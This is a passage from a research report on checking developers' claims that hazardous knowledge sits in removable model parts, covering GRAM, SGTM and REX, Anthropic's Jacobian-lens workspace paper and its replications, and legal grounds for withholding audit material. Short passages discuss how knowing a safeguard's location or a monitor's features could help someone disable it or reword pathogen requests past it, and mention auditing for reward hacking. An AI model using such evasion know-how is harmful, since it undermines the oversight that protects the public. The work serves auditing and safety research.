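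A simpler design did about as well in this test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each field. Removing the adapters leaves a filtered model by construction, which would make a claim about it easier to check. GRAM did better when all four of its modules were on, because they worked together while the adapters interfered with one another. It also did better when half the training text had no labels. In that test, on models with 400 million parameters, the ratio on removed fields was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

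Four modules that can each be on or off give sixteen configurations. The main results cover six of these: all off, each one on alone, and all on. The claim about the other ten depends on the modules combining as well in those configurations as they did in the all-on test.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the one with its modules off fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, which is encouraging. But Roland and colleagues also note that the larger models with their modules off were still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones. This matters because a safety threshold would presumably depend on what a model can do rather than on how it compares with an unrestricted model.

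All these scores measure next-token prediction, and nobody in the study asked the models to carry out a dangerous task. The researchers also don't know whether instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, would preserve the separation. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

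SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with a finished model and try to move hazardous knowledge into new parts. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain experts and a router.

The researchers added eight experts to every such layer. The new experts began as copies of existing ones that were more active on hazardous text than on general text, and the researchers weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while added penalties pushed the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The researchers then deleted the new experts and used RMU to clean up what remained.

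The tests covered three open-weight models (Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4) and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Scores were 9.5 to 48.4 points lower without the new experts. Across 48 comparisons on general benchmarks, the median change was 0.6 points.

The largest fall, for Qwen3.5 on biology, needs some unpacking. The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing scores 25%.

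| Stage (Qwen3.5, WMDP biology, %) | New experts attached | New experts removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the move | 81.8 | 62.9 | 18.9 |
| After the clean-up | 80.8 | 32.4 | 48.4 |
| After further general training | 81.7 | 42.8 | 38.9 |

Before the clean-up, deleting the new experts lowered the score by 18.9 points, the largest drop among the six combinations of model and field. The smallest was 1.5 points. Larger drops appear only after RMU has suppressed much of the knowledge remaining in the old parts.

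Reattaching the experts after the clean-up restores the score, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in them. This is only partly convincing, because the rest of the model had scored 62.9% without the new experts and therefore held much of the knowledge itself. The clean-up altered only three early layers, so the reattached experts may give biology text a way round the damaged layers to knowledge still present in later ones.

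Jin and colleagues also ran the control that a localisation claim needs, deleting the same number of old experts at random. They ran it for one of the six combinations, Intern-S2 on biology, before the clean-up. The intact model scored 79.4%. Random deletion left the score at 78.9%, averaged over five draws, while deleting the new experts cut it to 64.3%. This is decent evidence that the new experts held some of the knowledge, but the control applies to the 15-point fall at that stage, not to the 32-point fall reported for the same model after the clean-up.

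Some losses were much larger than the median of 0.6 points. In Gemma 4, removing the cybersecurity experts after the clean-up lowered the cybersecurity and school maths scores by 9.5 points each. In Qwen3.5, the whole biology procedure cut the average on ten ordinary biology and health subjects from 86.9% to 66.9%, enough for a hospital using the public version to notice. Other subjects lost less than three points.

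REX resisted relearning better than the methods Jin and colleagues compared it with. After the same general training, Qwen3.5 treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on biology, while the REX model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But to get this result, the developer has to keep the new experts attached during that training and delete them afterwards. When they deleted the experts first, the model reached 63.0%. Someone who downloads a public version and trains it further is closer to that situation.

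The study has no filtered baseline, which would have required retraining all three models from scratch. It is therefore hard to say whether 32.4% is near the score of a model that never read the hazardous text.

### What an outsider would need to check a deployed model

Suppose a developer announces that its closed model has a virology module and that most customers get the model with that module turned off. To check this claim, outsiders would need the boundaries of the module, the rule used to label the training data, the labelled data, a baseline model trained on filtered data, and evidence of which configuration customers get.

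The boundaries of the removable part are the easiest item to supply, because the developer chose them and can list the neurons, or the experts and their router entries.

The labelling rule determines what counts as "virology". Shilov and colleagues gave each Wikipedia article a single topic, so an article filed under medicine counted as non-biology however much biology it contained. Roland and colleagues used virology papers from one repository. A developer could honestly report that its virology module works and still have taught the general weights a lot of virology from web pages. The rule should also include how often target text could change those weights, because GRAM's results depend on that frequency.

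Even a sensible rule can be inaccurate in practice. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text, but fewer than half of the texts it flagged were hazardous. To count such mistakes, an outsider needs at least a sample of the labelled data, including texts the classifier passed as harmless. The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Roland and colleagues withheld labels at random, while a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text repeatedly, perhaps laboratory notes with unusual vocabulary. They list such systematic mistakes as an open question.

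Evidence about the served configuration matters because GRAM's modules can be switched on or off each time the model runs. The same installation could serve a vetted laboratory and the general public, so a test with the module off doesn't show which configuration a particular customer gets. The model's answers also wouldn't show whether a part has been removed or only switched off. Jin and colleagues compared removing their experts with switching them off and found scores within one standard error of each other. Proving which weights and settings are in use is a separate problem with its own techniques.

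### Why the filtered baseline is the hardest item

A filtered baseline shows how well a model can do in a field left out of its training data. Its score is rarely zero, because general knowledge carries over, and nobody can work it out from the modular model alone. The score was 0.78 in the stories experiment. For virology in a frontier model, it could be far lower, or it could be worryingly high.

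To produce one, somebody has to train a second model of the same design for about as long, on the same data minus the target text. This requires the whole training set, not just the labelled part, and the second training run is extremely expensive for a frontier model. An outsider is unlikely to have the data or the money, even with access to all of the original model's weights.

The developer has the data to train a filtered model for comparison but little reason to pay for the run, because GRAM's main attraction is that it replaces several filtered models with one. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, filtering took five training runs to cover five configurations, while GRAM took one. Anthropic calls the cost of training separate filtered versions of a frontier model prohibitive. A developer that adopts GRAM to avoid that cost will, almost by definition, lack the filtered model needed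 to check whether GRAM worked.

As a compromise, the developer could train pairs of small models, one modular and one filtered, using the production data and labelling rule, and show how the gap between them changes with size. The GRAM scaling study is a template for this, but it also shows how limited such evidence can be. It compared only one filtered configuration at each size, with a single training run per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the field it kept was out of line with the trend, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients during training. An outsider extrapolating to a much larger model would therefore be relying on a narrow range of sizes, with an out-of-trend result at the largest.

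Another compromise is to train one filtered baseline for the most dangerous field and accept weaker evidence for the others. This reserves the expensive comparison for the field where a mistake would do the most harm.

The filtered Wikipedia models did better on general topics than the SGTM model, so part of any difference in relearning could have come from general quality. Shilov and colleagues checked this by also comparing SGTM with earlier versions of the filtered models, saved when they performed about as well as SGTM on general topics. An outsider would need those saved versions too to repeat the check.

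### Releasing the model with the module deleted

A developer could also remove the hazardous module, keep it private, and publish the remaining weights, which outsiders could then examine without asking permission. Roland and colleagues suggest this use for GRAM, and REX produces a public version in the same way.

Outsiders could then do much of the testing for whether the capability is absent. They could run hazardous-knowledge benchmarks without a filter or refusal system blocking answers, probe every layer for traces, and measure how quickly the capability returns with further training. Quick recovery would be strong evidence against the developer's claim, since models treated with RMU or MaxEnt regain lost knowledge much faster than models trained on filtered data. Slow recovery would be harder to interpret without a baseline. A low score on virology questions also wouldn't show how well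 the model could use virology text pasted into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as models trained on filtered data are.

Outsiders can't tell from the published weights whether the module held the capability. The weights would look much the same if the developer had filtered virology out of the training data and attached a module that learned almost nothing. SGTM's default version came close to this, since it was poor at biology even before deletion. To distinguish the two cases, an outsider would have to compare the model with and without the module, but the developer has withheld the module.

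Which history is true hardly matters to someone worried only about misuse of the published weights, because the capability is missing either way. It does matter to the developer's other customers if the developer sells a closed version with the module attached and promises that switching the module off removes the capability. The public release supports that promise only if the two versions share all their other weights. REX's two versions do, because one is the other with some experts deleted. With a closed product, outsiders would have to trust that the shared weights match or ask for proof, and any later training of one version alone would end the match.

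A developer could narrow the gap by leaving a harmless module, such as GRAM's Lisp module, in the release. Outsiders could switch it on and off, compare it with random parts of the same size, and check whether the model's Lisp ability is located there. This would test the training method on the released model without releasing the virology module. It wouldn't show whether virology is confined to its own module, because virology is probably more entangled with general biology than Lisp is with other programming languages.

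## Repeating the work on an open model

A developer that won't release any version of its model can still publish its method. Outsiders can then try the method on a surrogate, an open-weight model they study in place of the closed one. This is the most common compromise between confidentiality and checking, and it requires little of the developer. Because the model is different, the result is a replication rather than a reproduction, and its value depends on how much one model's internals reveal about another's.

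Anthropic's July 2026 paper on Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a good case to examine because its method takes little compute and several outsiders have tried it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens formula starts from h(ℓ, t), the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. A small enough change to this vector produces a proportional change in the final residual stream, at position t and at later positions. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records how much each number in the final vector changes per unit of change in each number in h(ℓ, t).

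The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so Anthropic's researchers averaged it:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply W, the model's own unembedding matrix:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

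Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging separates concepts the model could put into words in many contexts from those that happen to lead to a word in one prompt.

The formula describes the general method, but the default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. Someone working from the formula alone would therefore build a slightly different lens.

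The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the researchers' name for the set of points that can be built by combining a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations but has a large influence on what Claude reports. In one test, Claude silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it, while the researchers swapped the chosen concept for another. Swapping only the part of the concept inside the J-space put the replacement among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up about 93% of the concept's variance, did so in only 5%.

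The evidence for the claim about layers is different. For each pair of layers, the researchers compared how the tokens' directions are arranged relative to one another and plotted the similarities as a grid. The grid shows three blocks: the early layers, a long middle stretch where concepts are readable, and a short final stretch. Other measurements change at roughly the same depths. For example, in the middle stretch the top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next.

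They call the middle stretch a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. They add that the change is more gradual in some models, that some have smaller blocks within the large ones, and that plotting only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the edges look sharper than they are. They also call their choice of the upper boundary "somewhat post-hoc".

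### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released the prompts from its experiments along with the code and the demonstration on open models. The paper includes pseudocode and interactive readouts from Claude. Other people have built on the code, and *Jacobian Lens*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for specific models.

Anthropic's list of released material doesn't include Claude's weights, its recorded activations, the lens matrices fitted to Claude or the 1,000 prompts used to fit them. The paper describes the prompts only as a sample resembling pretraining data. It rescales layer numbers to run from 0 to 100, so readers can't tell how many layers Sonnet 4.5 has or which 25 the researchers plotted.

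An outsider therefore has the readout tool, the prompts and the approximate boundaries of the band, but nothing to ablate or patch in Claude.

### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic sent an advance draft to several experts and published their responses in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One expert was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Anthropic's own tests suggest that 25 is plenty, since even ten prompts gave a better lens than two older tools.

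| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model is about to name | weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think of something during another task | moderate success |
| Comparing directions across layers | similar blocks but less clean, with the middle made up of two or three overlapping bands |
| Finding and swapping a hidden step, multilingual prompts | replicated |
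| The same, prompts with typing errors | replicated |
| The same, word association | low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| The same, two-step factual questions | some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| The same, poetry and arithmetic | failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims held. He believes models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens is a useful way to read it. He isn't convinced of all the finer details about this memory, some of which may have other explanations or may not generalise between models.

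His conclusion is more favourable than the table alone would justify. That is reasonable, because he also relied on the experiments on Claude, which he found overwhelming, and he had already suspected that such a memory existed. But readers shouldn't treat his endorsement as if it were based on the Qwen results alone.

The two-step questions test whether the model takes a hidden step at all. Nanda's example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If a model first works out "France" and uses it to find "Paris", then replacing "France" partway through should change the answer. In layers where the model has found the country but not yet the capital, replacing "France" should also work better than replacing "Paris". But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, because both include something like general Frenchness. Replacing "France" would then change the answer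 only because it partly replaces "Paris" too, and the model needn't have taken two steps.

In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against the overlap explanation. In Qwen, the two worked about equally well on some prompts, but swapping the answer worked better across the whole set. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. He may be right, but until someone tests a capable open model on harder questions, the best evidence for a hidden step comes only from Anthropic.

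Repeating the work does not take many resources. The group also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts, in about an hour on eight processors. A coding agent given the paper did most of the replication fairly well, although Nanda recommends checking its work.

The group also found a pattern that Anthropic had not reported, in which four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does this mean" appeared when Qwen processed puns, lines of verse and other text whose genre was unclear. The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token, and Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. Steering the activations away from the four tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun, though ablating them had little effect. These results are preliminary. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies do something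 similar that the lens can't identify, so a surrogate may reveal a mechanism that the same tool would miss in the original.

### Failures that look like successes

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an unsuccessful attempt to get the lens to work. The method was rewritten to run on an ordinary processor, and the new code was checked in two ways. First, J(ℓ) was replaced with a matrix that changes nothing, which should turn the lens into the logit lens, an older tool that applies W directly to the activations. The two outputs matched exactly. Second, the calculated gradients were compared with the effects of small changes to the network itself, and they agreed to within about one part in a million.

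These checks make a bug in the lens calculation unlikely, although they don't cover the experiments that use it. The failure still has little bearing on Claude, because GPT-2 is old and small. Anthropic's researchers left open whether smaller models have a weaker workspace or none at all.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes getting the conventions wrong four times. Each wrong version produced plausible numbers and sensible-looking patterns, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. One of the conventions was whether "layer ℓ" means the vector entering a layer or the vector leaving it, which matters for a claim about layers.

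An outsider with no reference to check against could report a success or failure that came from an indexing error. A developer can guard against such mistakes by publishing a reference lens for at least one open model, which reveals nothing about its closed model.

### Do open models have the three blocks?

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, attacked the paper in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Most of his criticism concerns consciousness. He argues that a tool built to find what a model can report will naturally find reportable things, so calling the result a workspace makes the theory impossible to refute.

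He makes an exception for the blocks of layers. Anthropic calculates the lens separately at each layer, so nothing in the method forces neighbouring layers to resemble one another. The block pattern is therefore one of the few predictions that could fail, and he thinks it may already have. He points to an analysis by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who appears to have used Anthropic's code to draw the same kind of grid for a range of open models. Most of the grids don't divide sharply into three blocks, and some have too many.

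Hoel cautions that the analysis is early, isn't his own and isn't an exact replication. He says an exact replication would require more detail than Anthropic has released. He also points out that the paper shows a clean three-block grid for only one model, Sonnet 4.5.

Nanda's result on Qwen falls in between. He saw similar squares but counted four or five bands. Anthropic's own caveat about gradual transitions is consistent with this. All three are compatible with the modest conclusion that the lens's directions change character with depth in many models, but that models don't generally divide sharply into three bands.

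They disagree more about how much depends on the sharp edges. Hoel argues that a workspace must keep its contents in one continuous format across layers, and that a model without the blocks has no workspace even by a loose definition. But Anthropic's swapping and ablation experiments don't need a clean boundary. A concept could be readable and useful in the middle layers even if the band had blurred edges or several parts.

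The grids may also not be comparable, because Anthropic plotted only 25 layers. A plot of every layer in an open model could look smoother than Claude's even if the two models were organised identically. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the grid with every layer for each Claude model it studied, but that would reveal how many layers they have.

Two later papers offer reasons why the lens might behave differently from one model to another. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow and Qian (2026) derive that the lens tends to pick out directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across token positions and has a consistent effect in different contexts. They take no position on whether these properties are related to a workspace. If they are right, the band may mark the layers where many of a model's features have these properties,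 and there is no obvious reason for its boundaries to fall at the same depth in every model.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to models with a recurrent design. Researchers fit the tuned lens, an older tool, to a model's outputs, but they derive the Jacobian lens directly from the model's own computation. The paper therefore treats a failure of the lens as possible evidence about the architecture. Similarly, a failed replication on a model built very differently from Claude may be better evidence about that model than about Anthropic's claim.

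### Natural language autoencoders and introspection

The Jacobian lens can only list single tokens, while a natural language autoencoder produces sentences. The autoencoder is trained to turn an activation into a written description from which the activation can be rebuilt, so the description has to contain most of the activation's information. It can express relations and longer phrases, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that it takes much more compute and may produce details that the activations don't support.

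Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and released versions for open models. A commenter on instagraham's Hacker News post *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists these models as Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B. Outsiders can use the released versions to test whether the descriptions match what the open models compute. They learn less about Claude this way than they would from a comparable test of the Jacobian lens, because the lens is computed from a formula, while an autoencoder is a trained model that makes its own mistakes. If a version works well on Gemma, that shows the training method can work, but the version trained on Opus 4.6 could still be inaccurate.

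Nanda isn't fully convinced that these autoencoders are a good way to detect when a model has recognised a test. Anthropic found that they tended to agree with the Jacobian lens on this, but he considers that only modest support because both methods depend on how the model represents its vocabulary. He has similar reservations about Anthropic's comparison of auditing agents given different tools. Agents with the lens did about as well as those with the autoencoders in some settings and much worse at detecting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but he doubts that the autoencoders are reliable enough for anyone to be sure the comparison used the right answers.

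In Anthropic's experiments on introspection, researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The workspace paper includes a variant in which the researchers tell Claude that someone may have implanted a thought. Claude named the injected concept in most trials. For example, it reported lightning when the researchers injected the direction for "lightning".

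Attempts to repeat the introspection findings on open models have had mixed results. They include a study of 14 models and a null result on Llama 3.1 405B. That model is hard to dismiss as too small, but Meta trained it differently from Claude, and training may matter here. Anthropic found that Claude's later training as an assistant changes what appears in the J-space while the model is still reading the user's message. The Llama result is therefore good evidence that not all large models introspect in this way, but weak evidence about Claude. Hoel also objects that, with proper controls, the original results may not show introspection at all. A successful replication without those controls wouldn't answer that objection.

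### How often models agree for the same reasons

Most of these disputes turn on whether two models that behave alike also work alike. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this for eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. For each question, they recorded the model's log-odds, which express how strongly it favours one answer over the other:

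log-odds = log(probability of yes) − log(probability of no)

They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt. The change in log-odds shows how much the model relied on that sentence:

attribution = log-odds with the full prompt − log-odds without the sentence

Prediction fidelity measures how well one model's log-odds predict another's, and attribution fidelity does the same for the attributions. Both use r², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

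| Comparison (median over pairs of models) | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| All questions, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |

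The main result, in the first row, is that models that give the same answer often differ in which sentences matter. The score of 0.451 is well above chance (0.175, from shuffling the attributions) but far from the best possible (at least 0.913, from resampling).

The next four rows make the result harder to interpret. Two competent models will both favour yes when yes is correct and no when no is correct. Plotted against each other, their log-odds form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters produces a high r² even if the models agree on little within each one. Restricting the comparison to questions with the same correct answer removes this effect and nearly eliminates the gap between the two measures. Keeping only the questions that both models got right reverses the gap. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic, because this selection leaves little variation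 in one model's log-odds to predict from the other's.

So the gap between answers and reasons comes partly from how one measures agreement on answers. Agreement on reasons changes less, staying between about 0.43 and 0.56 in every row that uses whole sentences, which leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained. With single words, it falls to 0.168.

Choosing a surrogate because it looks similar inside is risky. Two models can attend to the same sentence and respond about as strongly, but be pushed towards different answers. Among the open models, average attention to each part of the prompt agreed very closely (median 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of another's attributions (0.002). When the researchers deleted a sentence, the size of the internal response was similar across models (0.843), but its direction relative to the answer agreed much less (0.201).

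A surrogate works better for some questions than others. The best open stand-in for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5 14B. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen correctly identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Guessing would score 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question scored 63%. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help predict when it would be right about GPT-4o. An outsider can use this result by relying on the surrogate only where the evidence is concentrated in one sentence.

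These experiments don't test localisation claims directly. Chlenski and colleagues deleted parts of the prompt rather than parts of the model, and studied tasks with fixed answers rather than open-ended writing. They also had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, whose interfaces don't provide the probabilities that the method needs. So outsiders can't use this method to measure how good a surrogate Qwen is for the model at the centre of the workspace dispute.

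### What a result on a surrogate implies

The title of Anthropic's paper refers to "language models" in general, but nearly all the evidence comes from Claude. If competent attempts to replicate the findings failed on several capable open models, that would be direct evidence against the general claim but only slight evidence against the claim about Claude, because those models may differ from Claude.

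A successful replication may be only weak evidence for the original finding, because a flaw in the method can also replicate. If the middle band is an artefact of the Jacobian lens, the lens may well produce a band in Qwen too. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks Claude's band is equally likely to be real or an artefact. They expect a capable open model to show the band 70% of the time if Claude's is real and 60% of the time if it is an artefact. A success then raises their confidence that Claude's band is real from 50% to only 54%, and a failure lowers it to 43%.

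Now suppose that the outsider looks for the band without using the lens, and that the artefact would produce a positive result only 20% of the time. A success raises the reader's confidence to 78%, and a failure lowers it to 27%. The same surrogate is now far more informative because the test no longer shares the original's most likely mistake. Nanda credits Anthropic for a check of this kind on Claude, in which, during arithmetic, directions calculated from simple differences in activations pointed to the same bands of layers as the lens did.

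Surrogates help much less with claims about a particular part of a particular model. Testing GRAM on an open model could show that the training method works, but not that a developer applied it properly to its closed product.

An outsider can sometimes get evidence about the original model by proposing a test for the developer to run. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, suggested in their commentary that Anthropic check whether Claude's activations settle suddenly on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. Anthropic revised the paper partly in response to their questions, and the later version includes the experiment with blended country names. Anthropic ran that experiment on Claude itself, but the public has only the company's account of the result.

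## What developers withhold, and on what grounds

Outsiders could check that result if Anthropic let them run their own tests on Claude. A developer that refuses to allow this can give four reasons: the material is a trade secret, other people have rights over the training data, someone could steal the weights, and someone could misuse knowledge of where a safeguard or a hazardous capability sits. None of these reasons applies to everything a localisation test needs.

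### Trade secrets in architecture and training methods

In *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, Maienza argues that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems rather than in its source code, and that developers therefore rely on trade secrets alongside patents or instead of them. To get a patent, an inventor has to publish the invention. A trade secret has no fixed term, but its protection ends when the information is no longer secret.

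Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret, and people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it or have ready access to it. Whoever lawfully controls the information must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The US federal test, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, is nearly the same. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. Neither law gives the owner a monopoly, so a competitor who discovers the same thing independently may use it.

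Under the legal test, whether a training recipe remains a trade secret depends partly on how the developer discloses it. If the developer shows it to five auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement, the industry still doesn't know the recipe, and the agreement counts as one of the reasonable steps the law requires. If an auditor leaks the recipe, the developer can sue the auditor and anyone who knowingly uses the leak. But if the developer publishes the recipe, it becomes generally known, and the developer has no trade-secret claim against a competitor who copies it.

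*Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) describes how judges in European competition cases can similarly restrict sensitive evidence to a "confidentiality ring", a small group of people who must not pass it on. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories. Trade-secret law is therefore a good reason not to publish information, but a much weaker reason for refusing all outside access to it.

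Some materials for a localisation test would qualify more easily than others. An unpublished training method would probably qualify, and a record of failed attempts might too, because a competitor could save money by not repeating them.

The positions of eight virology heads may not be a trade secret. Heads that have the same function appear in different places in different models, so a competitor would gain little from a list of positions in someone else's model. Unless the list also reveals something useful, such as the number of layers, it may have no commercial value, and without that it would not be a trade secret, however carefully the developer guarded it.

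Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always get at least black-box access, partly because it doesn't require developers to disclose proprietary algorithms or data, and that auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. They accept that some audits need more than black-box access. Audits of localisation claims are among these, because none of the tests for such claims can be run with black-box access alone.

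### Other people's rights in the training data

A developer may have licensed some of its training text on terms that forbid sharing it. Much of the rest may be copyrighted material from the web or contain personal data that privacy law protects. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor doesn't remove these obstacles, because the developer can't waive rights that belong to publishers or to the people the text describes.

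This is a strong reason not to publish a whole training set, and it can be a reason not to give one to an auditor. It also hinders checks of removal claims more than any other ground, because an outsider needs the whole training set to build a filtered baseline. But it hardly applies to the rule a developer used to label virology texts, or to the number of texts the rule labeled.

Copyright also gives developers a less respectable motive for silence, since a list of sources could help someone sue them. EU law deliberately overrides that motive by requiring a public summary of training content. The requirement's stated purpose, quoted by Margoni and King (2026), is to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. California also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data online, according to the summary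 of existing rules in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on the most powerful models.

The developers of Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM released their training data, so secrecy is not inevitable. However, a dataset chosen with publication in mind is much easier to publish than one that includes material under private licences.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's filters and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copy. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list preventing model theft among the field's unsolved technical problems and note that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

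This ground is the strongest of the four for the material it covers. A confidentiality agreement binds the auditor but does not stop a burglar or hacker from stealing the auditor's copy of the weights, and each additional copy also has to be protected.

The risk of theft justifies withholding very little besides the weights, though. Casper and colleagues found that an outsider can do interpretability work and further training on a model without being able to copy it. The risk is therefore a reason to keep the weights on the developer's machines, but not to refuse to run an outsider's ablation there.

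Companies that publish their weights have evidently decided that the benefits outweigh this risk. Their decision is weak evidence that the same is true for models with more dangerous capabilities, and outsiders have the most reason to want such models checked.

### Knowledge of where a safeguard sits

If a developer publishes the exact location of a safeguard or a hazardous capability, someone might use the information to try to disable the safeguard or to strengthen or restore the capability.

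For a closed model, this worry depends mostly on the previous one. A person with only a chat window can't ablate anything, so knowing which heads produce refusals is of little use to them. Someone who stole the weights could use the information at once, but could also search for the heads themselves. The compressed-sensing study found small sets of important heads by running a test a few hundred times, so keeping the location secret would probably delay a competent thief only briefly.

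The argument for withholding details is stronger for monitors. Ladner and Althoff showed that swapping words for synonyms could make a request about a pathogen look like one about workplace culture. Someone who knew which features a monitor checked could search for such rewordings, and might need only the public interface to use them.

The case for withholding is also better for some of the test materials. The labelled texts for a virology module are a collection of the virology that the developer considered most worth restricting. Even if every paper in it is already public, the selection could save a malicious reader a lot of work.

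Developers don't seem to regard approximate locations as dangerous. Anthropic published the rough depth of Claude's middle band, and Roland and colleagues described where GRAM puts its modules. A developer that withholds a location for safety reasons should therefore explain what an attacker could do with the precise location but not with an approximate one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes large language models. Margoni and King explain that Article 53 divides information by audience. Authorities get technical documentation, and companies that build on the model get the information they need to do so. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

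The documentation for authorities covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the main design choices. The public summary should name the main data collections and describe the other sources in general terms. That isn't enough detail to train a filtered baseline or to check how a developer labelled its virology texts.

Article 91 also lets the European Commission request the provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member states (Springlex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, 2024).

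The AI Office can do this when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the work and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but the wording seems broad enough to include a supervised ablation. A provider that refuses a request under either article risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

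These powers are for enforcing the Act, so they cover only some localisation claims. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and mitigate that risk. If a provider relied on a removable virology module to do so, the Commission could reasonably ask for evidence that the module works. It would have much less basis for asking about Claude's middle band, which is a research finding, not a safety measure Anthropic has to maintain.

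Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. Margoni and King stress that the article makes this protection subject to the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 but did not change Articles 53, 78, 91 and 92. The powers in Articles 91 and 92 took effect on 2 August.

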